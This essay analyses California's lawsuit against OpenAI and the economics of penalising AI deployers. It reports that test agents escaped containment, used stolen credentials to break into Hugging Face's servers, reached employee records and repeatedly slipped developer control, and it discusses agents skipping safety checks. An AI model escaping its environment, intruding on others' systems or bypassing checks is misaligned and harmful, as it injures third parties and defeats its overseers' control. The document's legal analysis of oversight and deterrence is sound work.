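A public authority can sue a deployer under older, more general laws even where no specific safety duty applies. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used two such laws against OpenAI in *People v. OpenAI*. Neither requires the state to prove that anyone lost money. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

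### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that ran on its own experimental models, so it was both developer and deployer. The agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

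California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 actions. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

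The damage is uncertain. In the introduction to its complaint, the state describes a break-in but gives no figure for Hugging Face's losses and does not allege that the agents destroyed its data. Hugging Face presumably had to pay for an investigation, like the server's owner who spent $40,000 after a strange login, so the attack was probably not strictly harmless. Some other incidents in the complaint also come close to harm. The state says agents reached employee records at other organisations, including names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). That puts those employees at risk of fraud, whether or not anyone misuses the data.

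### California's allegations

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in public products, and tested the models in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

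OpenAI, like AISI, may have had a good reason to leave off safeguards in testing. The alleged warning signs are more damaging. If OpenAI saw them and carried on, its position was much like that of the hospital whose manager read three alerts and left the agent running. If it missed them, the state can argue that its monitoring was poor.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of these incidents may have been harmless violations, but the number alone is weak evidence of how careful OpenAI was. Eighty incidents in 1,000 tests would be a far higher failure rate than 80 in 10 million, and a "loss of control" could be anything from a brief visit to a forbidden website to an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

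The last main allegation is that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks.

### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The state has to prove only one of the three:

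- A practice is **unlawful** if it breaks some other law. The state then has to prove whatever that law requires. If it relied on a computer crime that requires knowing access, for example, it would have to show whose knowledge counts when an agent acts alone.
- Courts disagree about when a practice is **unfair**. Some weigh the harm to victims against the usefulness of the practice, while others ask whether it offends a policy found in a specific law.
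- A practice is **fraudulent** if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to prove that anyone believed the statement or lost money because of it.

Under the weighing test for unfairness, OpenAI could argue that testing models for hacking ability is useful because it reveals dangers before release. The state could answer that a properly sealed environment would have provided the same benefit with less risk. This comparison resembles Learned Hand's formula, and a court could make it without a completed injury, but the court would still need evidence of how likely and how serious the potential harm was.

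Since voters amended California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) in 2004, private claimants have had to show an injury and a loss of money or property. The attorney general doesn't have to show either, so the state can seek a civil penalty for a violation that harmed nobody.

### Public nuisance

Typical examples of a public nuisance are a blocked road and a factory that pollutes a town's air. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Courts also require that the interference be substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant created or helped create it.

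A public authority can ask a court to end a nuisance without producing an injured claimant, but it must prove a real hazard to the public. Some courts have accepted hazards very different from physical obstructions such as a blocked road.

In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. The trial judge had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to find and remove the hazard. The appeals court limited the order to homes built before 1951, and the companies later settled for $305 million. The fund was meant to prevent future poisoning, so a home could qualify even if no child there had been hurt. The case is the best precedent for California's claim that it can act before the next attack.

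Rhode Island's supreme court had rejected a similar lead paint case in 2008. It held that the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children, and that many separate injuries in private homes do not add up to an interference with a public right, such as the right to clean air.

Courts have also disagreed over whether opioid companies are liable for public nuisance. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. The court feared that imposing liability without such control would leave nuisance law with no clear limits. That year, a California judge also rejected nuisance claims against several opioid manufacturers because the evidence did not connect their marketing to improper prescriptions. But in 2022, a federal judge in San Francisco held the pharmacy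 chain Walgreens liable after finding that its pharmacists had filled large numbers of suspicious prescriptions without adequate checks.

*People v. OpenAI* is easier than most of these cases in one respect, because a laboratory that runs its own agents chooses the test environment and can shut the test down. It is more like a factory with a leaking pipe, or Walgreens with its own pharmacies, than a paint manufacturer, which loses control of its product when it sells it.

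Interference with a public right is harder to show, because Hugging Face's servers are private property and OpenAI could argue that a break-in wrongs their owner, not the public. The state's answer is that a future escape could threaten almost any service that depends on a computer or the internet. A court would have to decide whether a risk to so many people is already a substantial interference or only the possibility of one. Walgreens does not settle this question, because San Francisco's opioid crisis had already killed many people.

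The state must also show that the danger continues. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed it on 1 October. A six-day pause would be weak evidence that the danger has passed. A court would learn more from testing whether OpenAI's new safeguards contain its agents.

A nuisance claim against the storage company would probably fail. Its agent skipped backup checks and put the files of the company's own customers at risk, and those customers can sue under their contracts if they lose anything. A hospital's 200 skipped allergy checks would be a closer case, but they too endanger particular patients more than the community at large.

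### What California wants from the court

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant found responsible. It also wants an injunction, the return of money that people lost through OpenAI's practices, and disgorgement of the company's gains. Under the nuisance claim, it wants OpenAI to remove the hazard.

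Restitution under the UCL may not help Hugging Face much. California courts generally understand it as the return of money that the defendant took from the victim, and a company that hired investigators paid them, not OpenAI. A customer who bought a subscription because of misleading safety statements would have a better claim.

Disgorgement is difficult because OpenAI earns nothing from an internal test that goes wrong. The state could try to recover what OpenAI saved by not building better controls, but it would need evidence of the amount. An injunction could matter more than any payment if it required secure test environments and live monitoring.

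### What counts as one violation

The UCL does not define what counts as one violation, so the total penalty depends heavily on how the court counts. The table shows the maximum penalty if the court found both defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, responsible for every violation. The figures come from California's allegations, except in the last row, which uses an invented number of people.

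| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each day of the attack, counting part of a day as a whole one | 3 | $15,000 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each person who received a misleading safety statement | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

California courts choose a unit for counting violations that suits the case, and most of their decisions concern deception. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), an appeals court upheld penalties that the trial judge had calculated per day for misleading price comparisons on a website. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which concerned pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted misleading communications and imposed $1,250 for each. The appeals court upheld $302 million of the resulting penalty.

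These cases offer little guidance on how to count dangerous acts by software. If a court counted every action, the penalty would depend on how the agent divides up its work, and the deployer of an agent that took 100 steps would pay far less than the deployer of one that did the same damage in 17,600. Counting each loss of control would be more sensible, because each is a separate failure of containment. But if one faulty setting caused all 80 losses of control, the court might see a single violation that lasted for months.

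The storage company would face the same uncertainty. A court could treat its missing lock as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500, or count each of its 100 skipped checks, with a maximum of $250,000. Judges can set lower penalties, and the UCL requires them to consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and what the defendant can afford. That discretion prevents absurd totals but makes the penalty hard to predict.

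### Liability for the danger and for the description

California alleges that OpenAI ran dangerous tests and that it described them misleadingly. Either claim could succeed or fail independently of the other.

Suppose the storage company promises on its website that its agent checks for a backup before every deletion. The agent skips 1% of checks, so the promise is false. If 5,000 customers read it, the maximum penalty for deception is 5,000 × $2,500 = $12.5 million. The company could end the deception by changing the website to say that the agent checks about 99% of the time, but the files would be in just as much danger. A company that said nothing about its checks might also avoid a deception claim, unless its silence made some other statement misleading.

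Deception is probably the easier claim for an authority to prove, because the state can compare a company's published statements with what it did, without estimating the probability of a disaster. The claim works best against specific statements. A court can check whether monitoring was continuous, as the company said, but a line such as "we take safety seriously" is usually too vague to be false.

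A safety policy that a laboratory publishes partly to reassure customers may count as commercial speech, even if the laboratory argues that the policy is not advertising. The California Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), after Nike had used press releases and letters to defend conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that such statements could be commercial speech because Nike was addressing customers about its own business, and it let a UCL claim proceed.

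Penalties for deception are a poor substitute for penalties for dangerous conduct because their size depends on the audience. A careful laboratory with a popular but inaccurate web page could owe more than a reckless one that published nothing. Such penalties may also lead companies to promise less, a problem California's SB 53 partly avoids by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is 400 times that of the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The title page of California's complaint cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute, not SB 53.

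### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has investigated the attack, published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The argument that OpenAI was not alone in having this problem has some merit. Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models, and AISI lost control of agents in the same month as OpenAI. But the fact that others had the same problem does not remove the danger or make a false statement true. The argument is more relevant to fairness between companies, or to whether better containment was technically possible at the time. If other laboratories ran similar tests without similar escapes, that would count against OpenAI.

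The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, but OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state's allegation, if true, would help explain why it sued OpenAI first. OpenAI's reports and notifications should still count in its favour when a judge sets a penalty, though they cannot undo a violation.

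### The campaign groups' suit

Four days before California filed its complaint, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups seek only an injunction, and as private claimants they could not obtain civil penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law anyway.

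The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes the July attack and several other incidents. It alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. It also quotes the companies' executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

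Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call it unlawful to develop systems that improve themselves, to pursue artificial general intelligence, or to deploy systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack third parties or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance.

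The hacking claim is the most concrete, because judges already know how to deal with intrusions into other people's computers. Granting the claim about general intelligence would mean banning a line of research because of what it may lead to. Amodei's 25% estimate is some evidence that the danger is serious, but it is a guess about the whole future of AI, so a judge could not use it to work out how much risk any one model adds. An order to contain tests properly would also address the recorded incidents, and it would be much less burdensome than an order to stop all new models.

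The groups must first show that they are entitled to sue. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to the threats from AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had used staff time to help members deal with an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the UCL's requirement of lost money or property by diverting resources in this way, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit itself. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of federal standing in 2024, so the choice of a state court matters.

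California's attorney general has none of the following problems that the private groups face. The companies can still argue that a group founded to campaign about AI was only doing its usual work when it responded to these incidents. They can also demand proof that each company's conduct, and not AI progress in general, caused the group to divert its resources. A private person who sues directly over a public nuisance must normally have suffered a special injury, different from everyone else's. The groups make their nuisance argument within the UCL claim, perhaps to avoid that rule, but a court may not let them.

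### Investigations

Authorities can also investigate before they have evidence of injury or a breach. On 3 August 2026, Alabama and 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve its records and stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it controlled them responsibly. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed the company on 24 August. Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of an investigation into whether OpenAI broke the Alabama Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. Alabama has not announced any finding that OpenAI broke these laws.

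A subpoena is especially useful for investigating harmless violations because it can force the deployer to hand over its log. The state could also use one to find out whether OpenAI's 80 losses of control were trivial, harmless only by luck, or harmful in ways that nobody has noticed.

Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, also includes a nuisance claim, but it concerns alleged harm from ChatGPT rather than escaped agents. Florida has since asked for an order halting OpenAI's work on new models unless someone outside the company supervises it. Bot Mutiny reported on 13 November that the judge had not ruled. It also cites press reports that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and that the EU's AI Office asked both companies for information about agents that had hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree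 about whether the EU AI Act applies to those incidents.

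## When penalising the act deters better than penalising the harm

California caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation, however much harm the violation could have caused. An economist would instead base the penalty on the risk, because a deployer that has to pay for the harm it risks has a reason to take every precaution that is worth the cost.

Let p be the probability that a violation causes harm, and L the size of the loss. Under a harm-based sanction, the deployer pays L when a loss occurs, so each violation costs it pL on average. Under an act-based sanction, it pays a fine of pL for every violation and nothing extra if a loss follows. At the storage company, p is 0.2% and L is $1 million, so pL is $2,000. Under either rule, its 100 skipped backup checks a year cost it $200,000 on average, so it would buy the $50,000 lock.

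Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, likewise find that penalising the act and penalising the harm deter equally if offenders are risk-neutral (they care only about the average cost). A company that fears ruin would rather pay 500 fines of $2,000 than $1 million in damages once, so the threat of damages would deter it more.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four other factors that can break the equivalence: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what the system costs to run. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) extends the comparison to criminal law, injunctions and taxes on risk.

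### Violations that nobody detects

A fine of pL is high enough only if the authority finds every violation. If it finds a share q of them, the fine has to rise to pL/q. In FindLaw's example, the right fine for an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection is $4,000.

With the same 25% chance of detection, the storage company's fine would be $2,000 / 0.25 = $8,000 per detected skip. The authority would find about 25 of the 100 skips, and the company would again pay about $200,000 a year.

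An authority can't easily measure q, because it has no record of the violations it misses. If it assumed q was 25% but found only 5% of violations, the company would expect to pay $40,000 a year and would not buy the lock. The authority can raise q by reading logs or by reducing penalties for deployers that report their own violations.

### Deployers that cannot pay

Suppose the storage company has only $300,000 to lose. A customer who loses $1 million of data can then recover at most $300,000, so each skip costs the company $600 on average instead of $2,000. Its expected liability falls from $200,000 a year to $60,000. (The exact figure is about $54,000, because the company can go bankrupt only once.)

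The company would still have barely enough reason to buy a $50,000 lock, but it would not buy one that cost $100,000, even though the lock would prevent $200,000 of losses. Fines of $8,000 would lead it to buy the lock at either price. If the authority detects skips independently of one another, the fines would total less than $300,000 in more than 99% of years, so the company could pay them.

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 but has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, so its expected harm is 100. The threat of damages deters this person only if they have assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50, equal to the benefit. A fine of 100 that is certain to be imposed for the act deters anyone with assets of at least 50.

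The gap widens as the harm becomes rarer. With a 0.2% chance of a harm of 50,000, the expected harm is still 100, but damages would deter only someone with at least 25,000 in assets.

Fines lose this advantage if the authority imposes them all at once. An inspector might read the storage company's whole log in one year out of four and find all 100 skips. The chance of detection is still 25%, but the fines for that year total $800,000, and the company can pay only $300,000. Its expected cost drops to $75,000 a year. An authority that deals with small deployers should therefore check samples often instead of reading whole logs occasionally.

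### Harm that nobody traces

Victims cannot sue if they don't know who harmed them. Shavell gives the examples of food poisoning and of cancers that appear long after a nuclear leak. An agent that leaks personal details creates the same problem, because a customer who suffers fraud two years later can rarely tell which company leaked the data.

If only 60% of the storage company's losses led to successful claims, its expected liability would fall to $120,000 a year. A court could correct for this by dividing damages by 0.6, just as an authority divides a fine by q, but courts do not make this adjustment when they award ordinary compensation. A log, however, records the skipped check whether or not anyone later traces the damage.

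This argument for fines is stronger for leaks than for deletions. Customers whose files have disappeared usually know who was storing them.

### Who knows the risk better

A court can award damages for a loss without estimating p, the probability of harm. Shavell points out that if a state does not know how likely someone is to step on an exposed live wire, it does better to charge for the injury than for leaving the wire exposed. The storage company knows which files have nightly copies and an outside authority does not, so damages have the advantage on this point.

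Penalising the act can deter better when the authority knows more about the danger than the people creating it. In Shavell's example, a state has learned that an insecticide causes cancer but its users have not, so the threat of liability would not make them stop. Similarly, an authority that collected reports from 1,000 storage companies would see about 200 losses a year, while each company would see about one every five years. The authority would therefore find out much sooner if a software update had made skipped checks more dangerous. It could warn the companies instead of penalising skipped checks, but a warning does little if a company could not pay for the loss.

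An authority can also choose a rule that requires less knowledge. Shavell observes that fire regulations concentrate on things like sprinklers and marked exits, which are clearly worth having and easy to check. They seldom cover details like how much wood a hotel stores in its basement. A fine of slightly more than $1,000 is enough to make a firm buy $1,000 of fire extinguishers, if the firm is certain to be fined for not having them.

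By the same reasoning, the authority could fine the storage company for the missing lock instead of for each skip. If it inspected every year, a fine just above $50,000 would be enough. If it inspected one year in four, the fine would have to exceed $200,000. The authority would need to know only that p is above 0.05%, the level at which the lock is worth its cost, so it could choose a fine that works even if its estimate of p were far from the true 0.2%. But it would have to accept equally safe alternatives to the lock, or it would force some companies to buy one they do not need.

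### The cost of handling many small cases

Damages save courts a lot of work, because courts deal only with careless acts that cause harm. Shavell thinks that punishing every dangerous act would plausibly lead to at least a thousand times as many tort cases. At the storage company, there are 500 skipped checks for every loss.

Shavell (2012) uses restaurants as an example in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and reduces the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the system prevents $3,000 of expected harm. Checking whether a restaurant has a sprinkler system costs $500.

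A regulator that checks every restaurant for sprinklers spends $500 on each. A court spends the same amount per check but checks only after a fire. Since 1% of restaurants with sprinklers have a fire, the court's average cost is $5 per restaurant with sprinklers. The regulator can save money with random inspections, but Shavell shows that the court keeps its advantage, because sprinklers reduce the number of fires that courts have to examine but not the number of inspections needed to get restaurants to install them.

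Shavell assumes that each check costs the same whoever makes it. This is a reasonable way to isolate his point, but logs could make the assumption badly wrong for AI agents. If a lawsuit over lost files costs $100,000 in total and 500 skipped backup checks lie behind the loss, the lawsuit costs $200 per skip. Fining every skip is cheaper if the authority can identify and process each one for less than $200, and software can find a skipped check in a log for far less than that. Establishing how dangerous the skip was may cost more, because the log alone seldom shows it. Logs therefore weaken Shavell's argument most for violations that are dangerous in nearly every case.

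### Frequent small losses and rare disasters

Large deployers soon pay for frequent harms. In an invented example, a storage provider has assets of $500 million and an agent that skips 50,000 checks a year. Each skip has a 1 in 500 chance of destroying a file worth $1,000, and a 1 in 50 million chance of causing a failure that wipes out all customer data, at a cost of $5 billion.

| | Lost files | Total failure |
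|---|---|---|
| Expected number per year | 100 | 0.001 |
| Expected loss per year | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Chance of none in 20 years | Practically zero | 98% |
| Provider's expected payment per year | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Damages work well for the lost files because the provider pays for roughly 100 of them every year and would notice within months if the number doubled. An authority would add little by fining it for the same risk.

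Total failures account for 98% of the expected loss, but the provider will probably never pay for one. Because its assets are limited, the threat of liability is only a tenth as strong as it should be. A manager who plans to stay for five years has a 99.5% chance of leaving before a total failure happens, and may have little reason to spend this year's budget on preventing one.

A fine of $100 per skip would charge the provider for this risk now, at $5 million a year. But nobody could learn from experience that the probability of harm is 1 in 50 million. An authority whose estimate was off by a factor of ten would set the fine at $10 or $1,000. Act-based sanctions are therefore most needed where the probability of harm is hardest to estimate. Weil's punitive damages require a similar guess. A rule that requires a specific safeguard, such as backups that the agent cannot delete, depends less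 on an exact estimate.

*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that the tort system is more effective than regulation when harm is very unlikely, because writing and enforcing regulations is slow and expensive. That is persuasive if the deployer could pay for the rare loss, as when an agent destroys one valuable archive. But the paper favours regulation where companies could not pay for the harm they cause, and almost no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

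### Charging twice

Full fines on top of full damages would cost the storage company an average of $4,000 per skip. This would charge the company twice, as risk-based damages would, and subtracting one payment from the other would again do little to correct it.

*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) suggests a better correction, which is to hold injurers fully liable for the harm they cause and charge them for risk only to cover harm that would escape a lawsuit. A similar correction works when a deployer has too few assets to pay for the full loss. The fine per detected violation should then be p(L − D)/q, where p is the probability that a violation causes a loss, L is the size of the loss, D is the amount the deployer pays on average when a loss occurs, and q is the probability that a violation is detected.

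| Storage company's situation | D | Fine if the authority detects every skip | Fine if it detects 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for every loss in full | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| It pays in full for 60% of losses | $600,000 | $800 | $3,200 |
| It has only $300,000 | $300,000 | $1,400 | $5,600 |
| Nobody can make it pay damages | $0 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

In each row, the fines and damages together cost the company about $200,000 a year. The first row implies that a deployer that can and will pay for any loss does not need fines for harmless violations to make it careful. There may be reasons other than deterrence to fine it, such as what it deserves.

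In practice the authority would have to estimate D as well as p and q. One rough approach would be to set lower fines for deployers that prove they have enough money or insurance to cover a large loss.

Shavell (1983) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that combining liability with regulation is usually best, since regulators misjudge risks and injurers may escape suit or lack the money to pay damages. The regulator can then set a modest minimum and leave the rest to the courts. It might require the lock, while a court in a case about lost files could also examine how the company tested its updates. Shavell (2012) argues that complying with a regulation should not protect a company from a negligence claim, because a regulator cannot practically check everything a court can.

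### What insurance changes

Insurance can weaken the incentive that damages create. Suppose an insurer covers all the storage company's losses for $240,000 a year, of which $40,000 covers the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer cannot see the logs and charges every storage company the same, the lock saves the company nothing. Economists call this moral hazard. A deductible of $100,000 per loss would leave the company with an average cost of $20,000 a year, still less than the price of the lock.

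If the insurer reads the logs, it can reduce the premium by up to $200,000 for a company with a lock. The premium then works much like an act-based sanction, because the company pays for skipped checks even in years without a loss.

A company with only $300,000 would have little reason to buy this policy. It would pay $240,000 a year to avoid about $60,000 in expected costs of its own, and most of the benefit would go to customers it could not have compensated. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, as Weil proposes, but only if insurers are willing to sell it.

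Many American insurers used to cover AI losses under ordinary policies that did not mention AI, but they are now moving away from these risks. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. One excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) quotes the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has an interest in drawing attention to this gap in cover.

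Insurers have two good reasons to be cautious. First, a single error can produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a faulty vision system on a production line that approves thousands of defective products before anyone notices. Second, many companies rely on the same few models and suppliers, so one failure could affect thousands of policyholders, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*. That is a problem because insurers normally rely on only a few customers having heavy losses in the same year.

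There is also little loss history from which to set a price. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear. But *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) describes a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that companies using other firms' AI tools carry most of the risk and have only patchy insurance cover. Logs of harmless violations could supply some of the missing evidence, since violations accumulate much faster than losses.

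Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that recently raised $10 million, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer would have a direct interest in preventing harmless violations, since any of them could have led to a claim.

When an insurer excludes AI from its coverage, a rich deployer has to pay for the harm it causes and so has more reason to prevent that harm. A poor deployer pays only until its money runs out, and its victims are not compensated for the rest. An authority could still make the poor deployer careful by fining it for unsafe decisions, provided the law did not let the deployer insure against the fines.

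For the largest risks, even a rich, insured deployer may be unable to pay. In *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity. The company's insurance had already not covered all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### Fines that stop useful work

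Too high a fine can make a deployer abandon an agent that does more good than harm. Suppose no lock is available, and the storage company saves $500,000 a year by having its agent do the deletions instead of employees. The skipped checks cause expected losses of $200,000 a year, so the agent's net benefit is $300,000 a year.

With full liability for losses, the company would pay an average of $200,000 a year and keep the agent. But if the authority believed that p was 2% instead of 0.2%, it would fine the company $20,000 per skip, or $2 million a year, and the company would stop using the agent. Even an estimate just above 0.5% would have the same effect. If the estimate were too low, at 0.04%, the fines would come to $40,000 a year, and a company that could buy a $50,000 lock would not do so.

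Overestimating p, the probability of harm, is much less dangerous when a cheap precaution exists. For example, a storage company can avoid even absurdly high fines by installing a lock, and nobody loses anything useful. An authority should therefore be more willing to fine deployers for leaving out a known safeguard than for violations they have no good way to prevent.

Authorities can also be wrong about whether a violation took place. If an automatic checker reviewed all 10,000 deletion jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the proper ones, the company would pay for 100 real skips and 99 false ones without a lock. With a lock, it would still pay for about 100 false ones, or $200,000 a year at $2,000 each. The lock would still save it almost $200,000, so its reason to be careful would be nearly as strong as before, but the false flags would make the agent much more expensive to run. The disputed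 blocks in the *NOMOS* tests suggest that such mistakes are a realistic worry.

Damages also leave room for error, because under a negligence rule a court must decide whether the deployer was careless. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) allows for mistakes about precautions by courts as well as regulators. A deployer that fears being wrongly found careless may give up useful work, and a clear rule about which precautions are enough could reassure it. This is a reason to give compliance with a good safety standard some weight in court, even if Shavell is right that it should not be a complete defence.

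Finally, an authority has to consider what a deployer would use instead of the agent. If employees skipped 3% of the backup checks, replacing the agent with them would raise the expected losses from $200,000 to $600,000 a year. But employees may leave no log of the checks they skip, so an authority that fined only the violations it could see would reward the company for switching to the more dangerous option.

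## What penalties do to monitoring and self-reporting

A company that keeps using its agent can also log less, delete logs sooner or leave them unread, so that an authority sees fewer violations. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) showed that a company fined for every violation that comes to light may gain by looking for them less.

### Why a fine can discourage monitoring

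Arlen wrote about companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. When such a company monitors its employees, they commit fewer crimes, but the authorities are more likely to learn of the crimes that still occur. If the added detection raises the company's expected penalties more than the drop in crime lowers them, the company saves money by not monitoring.

Suppose the storage company has no lock and pays $8,000 for each skipped backup check that the authority finds. It is considering a monitoring system that costs $40,000 a year. Its engineers would use the records to correct the agent, which would halve the number of skips. But the authority could read the same records, and its chance of finding each skip would rise from 25% to 75%. (These figures are invented.)

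| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped checks per year | 100 | 50 |
| Share the authority finds | 25% | 75% |
| Fines per year | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Customers' expected losses per year | $200,000 | $100,000 |

The system would cost $40,000 and prevent $100,000 of expected losses, but it would leave the company $140,000 a year worse off. A higher fine would discourage monitoring even more. At $16,000 per skip, the company would pay $400,000 without monitoring and $600,000 with it.

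The effect can be stronger for agents than for employees. An employee may follow a rule because someone is watching, but an agent has no job to lose, so monitoring helps mainly if people act on what they find. If the storage company collected better logs but never corrected the agent, there would still be 100 skips, and the company's fines would total $600,000.

Fines do not discourage precautions that only prevent violations. The company would still buy a $50,000 lock, because a deletion the lock blocks is not a violation. But a company that does not read its logs may not realise it needs a lock.

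Damages discourage monitoring less than penalties do, because customers notice harm such as missing files whether or not the company monitors its agent. When a violation causes no harm, the company's log is often the only evidence, so an authority's findings depend largely on what the company records and, if California's allegations about OpenAI's subpoena responses are true, on what it hands over.

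### Lower fines or a duty to monitor

One remedy is a lower fine per violation for companies that monitor. The right fine is the expected harm divided by the chance of detection, so when monitoring raises that chance to 75%, the fine should fall to $2,000 / 0.75, or about $2,667. The storage company would then pay $100,000 a year in fines if it monitored, half of what it pays without monitoring. Any fine below about $4,267 per violation would make the $40,000 monitoring system worth buying.

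The authority has to check that the monitoring works, or a company could claim the lower fine for a system that finds almost nothing. An inspector could check a sample of the agent's jobs by hand and compare the results with what the system flagged.

Some lawyers would give companies with good compliance programmes a complete defence. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* reports that Arlen opposes such a defence but supports agreements in which a prosecutor holds back charges while the company meets certain conditions. Under a complete defence, a company that monitored well would face no fine, so the threat of one would give it no reason to correct the problems it found.

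The other remedy is a separate duty to monitor, with a penalty that doesn't depend on the number of violations. If the fine stayed at $8,000 per skip, the penalty for not monitoring would have to exceed $140,000 a year. An authority can usually check whether a company has a working monitoring system more easily than it can count violations at a company without one. However, the storage company would then pay $340,000 a year for fines and monitoring, while the remaining skips cause expected losses of only $100,000. A company that gained $300,000 a year from its agent would stop using it, even though the agent was worth more than its total cost to everyone. A modest duty combined with a lower fine would avoid this.

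### What a company should pay when it reports itself

An authority can also charge companies less if they self-report, meaning they disclose a violation they have found. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the charge should be. If the authority finds a share q of violations and fines each one s, staying silent costs qs on average. A company that cares only about average cost will report if the charge for reporting, r, is no higher than qs, so the authority should set r at or slightly below qs.

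For the storage company, qs is 0.25 × $8,000 = $2,000. At a charge of $1,900, it would save $100 per skip by reporting. It would still pay $190,000 a year for 100 skips, so it would have almost as much reason to prevent them as before.

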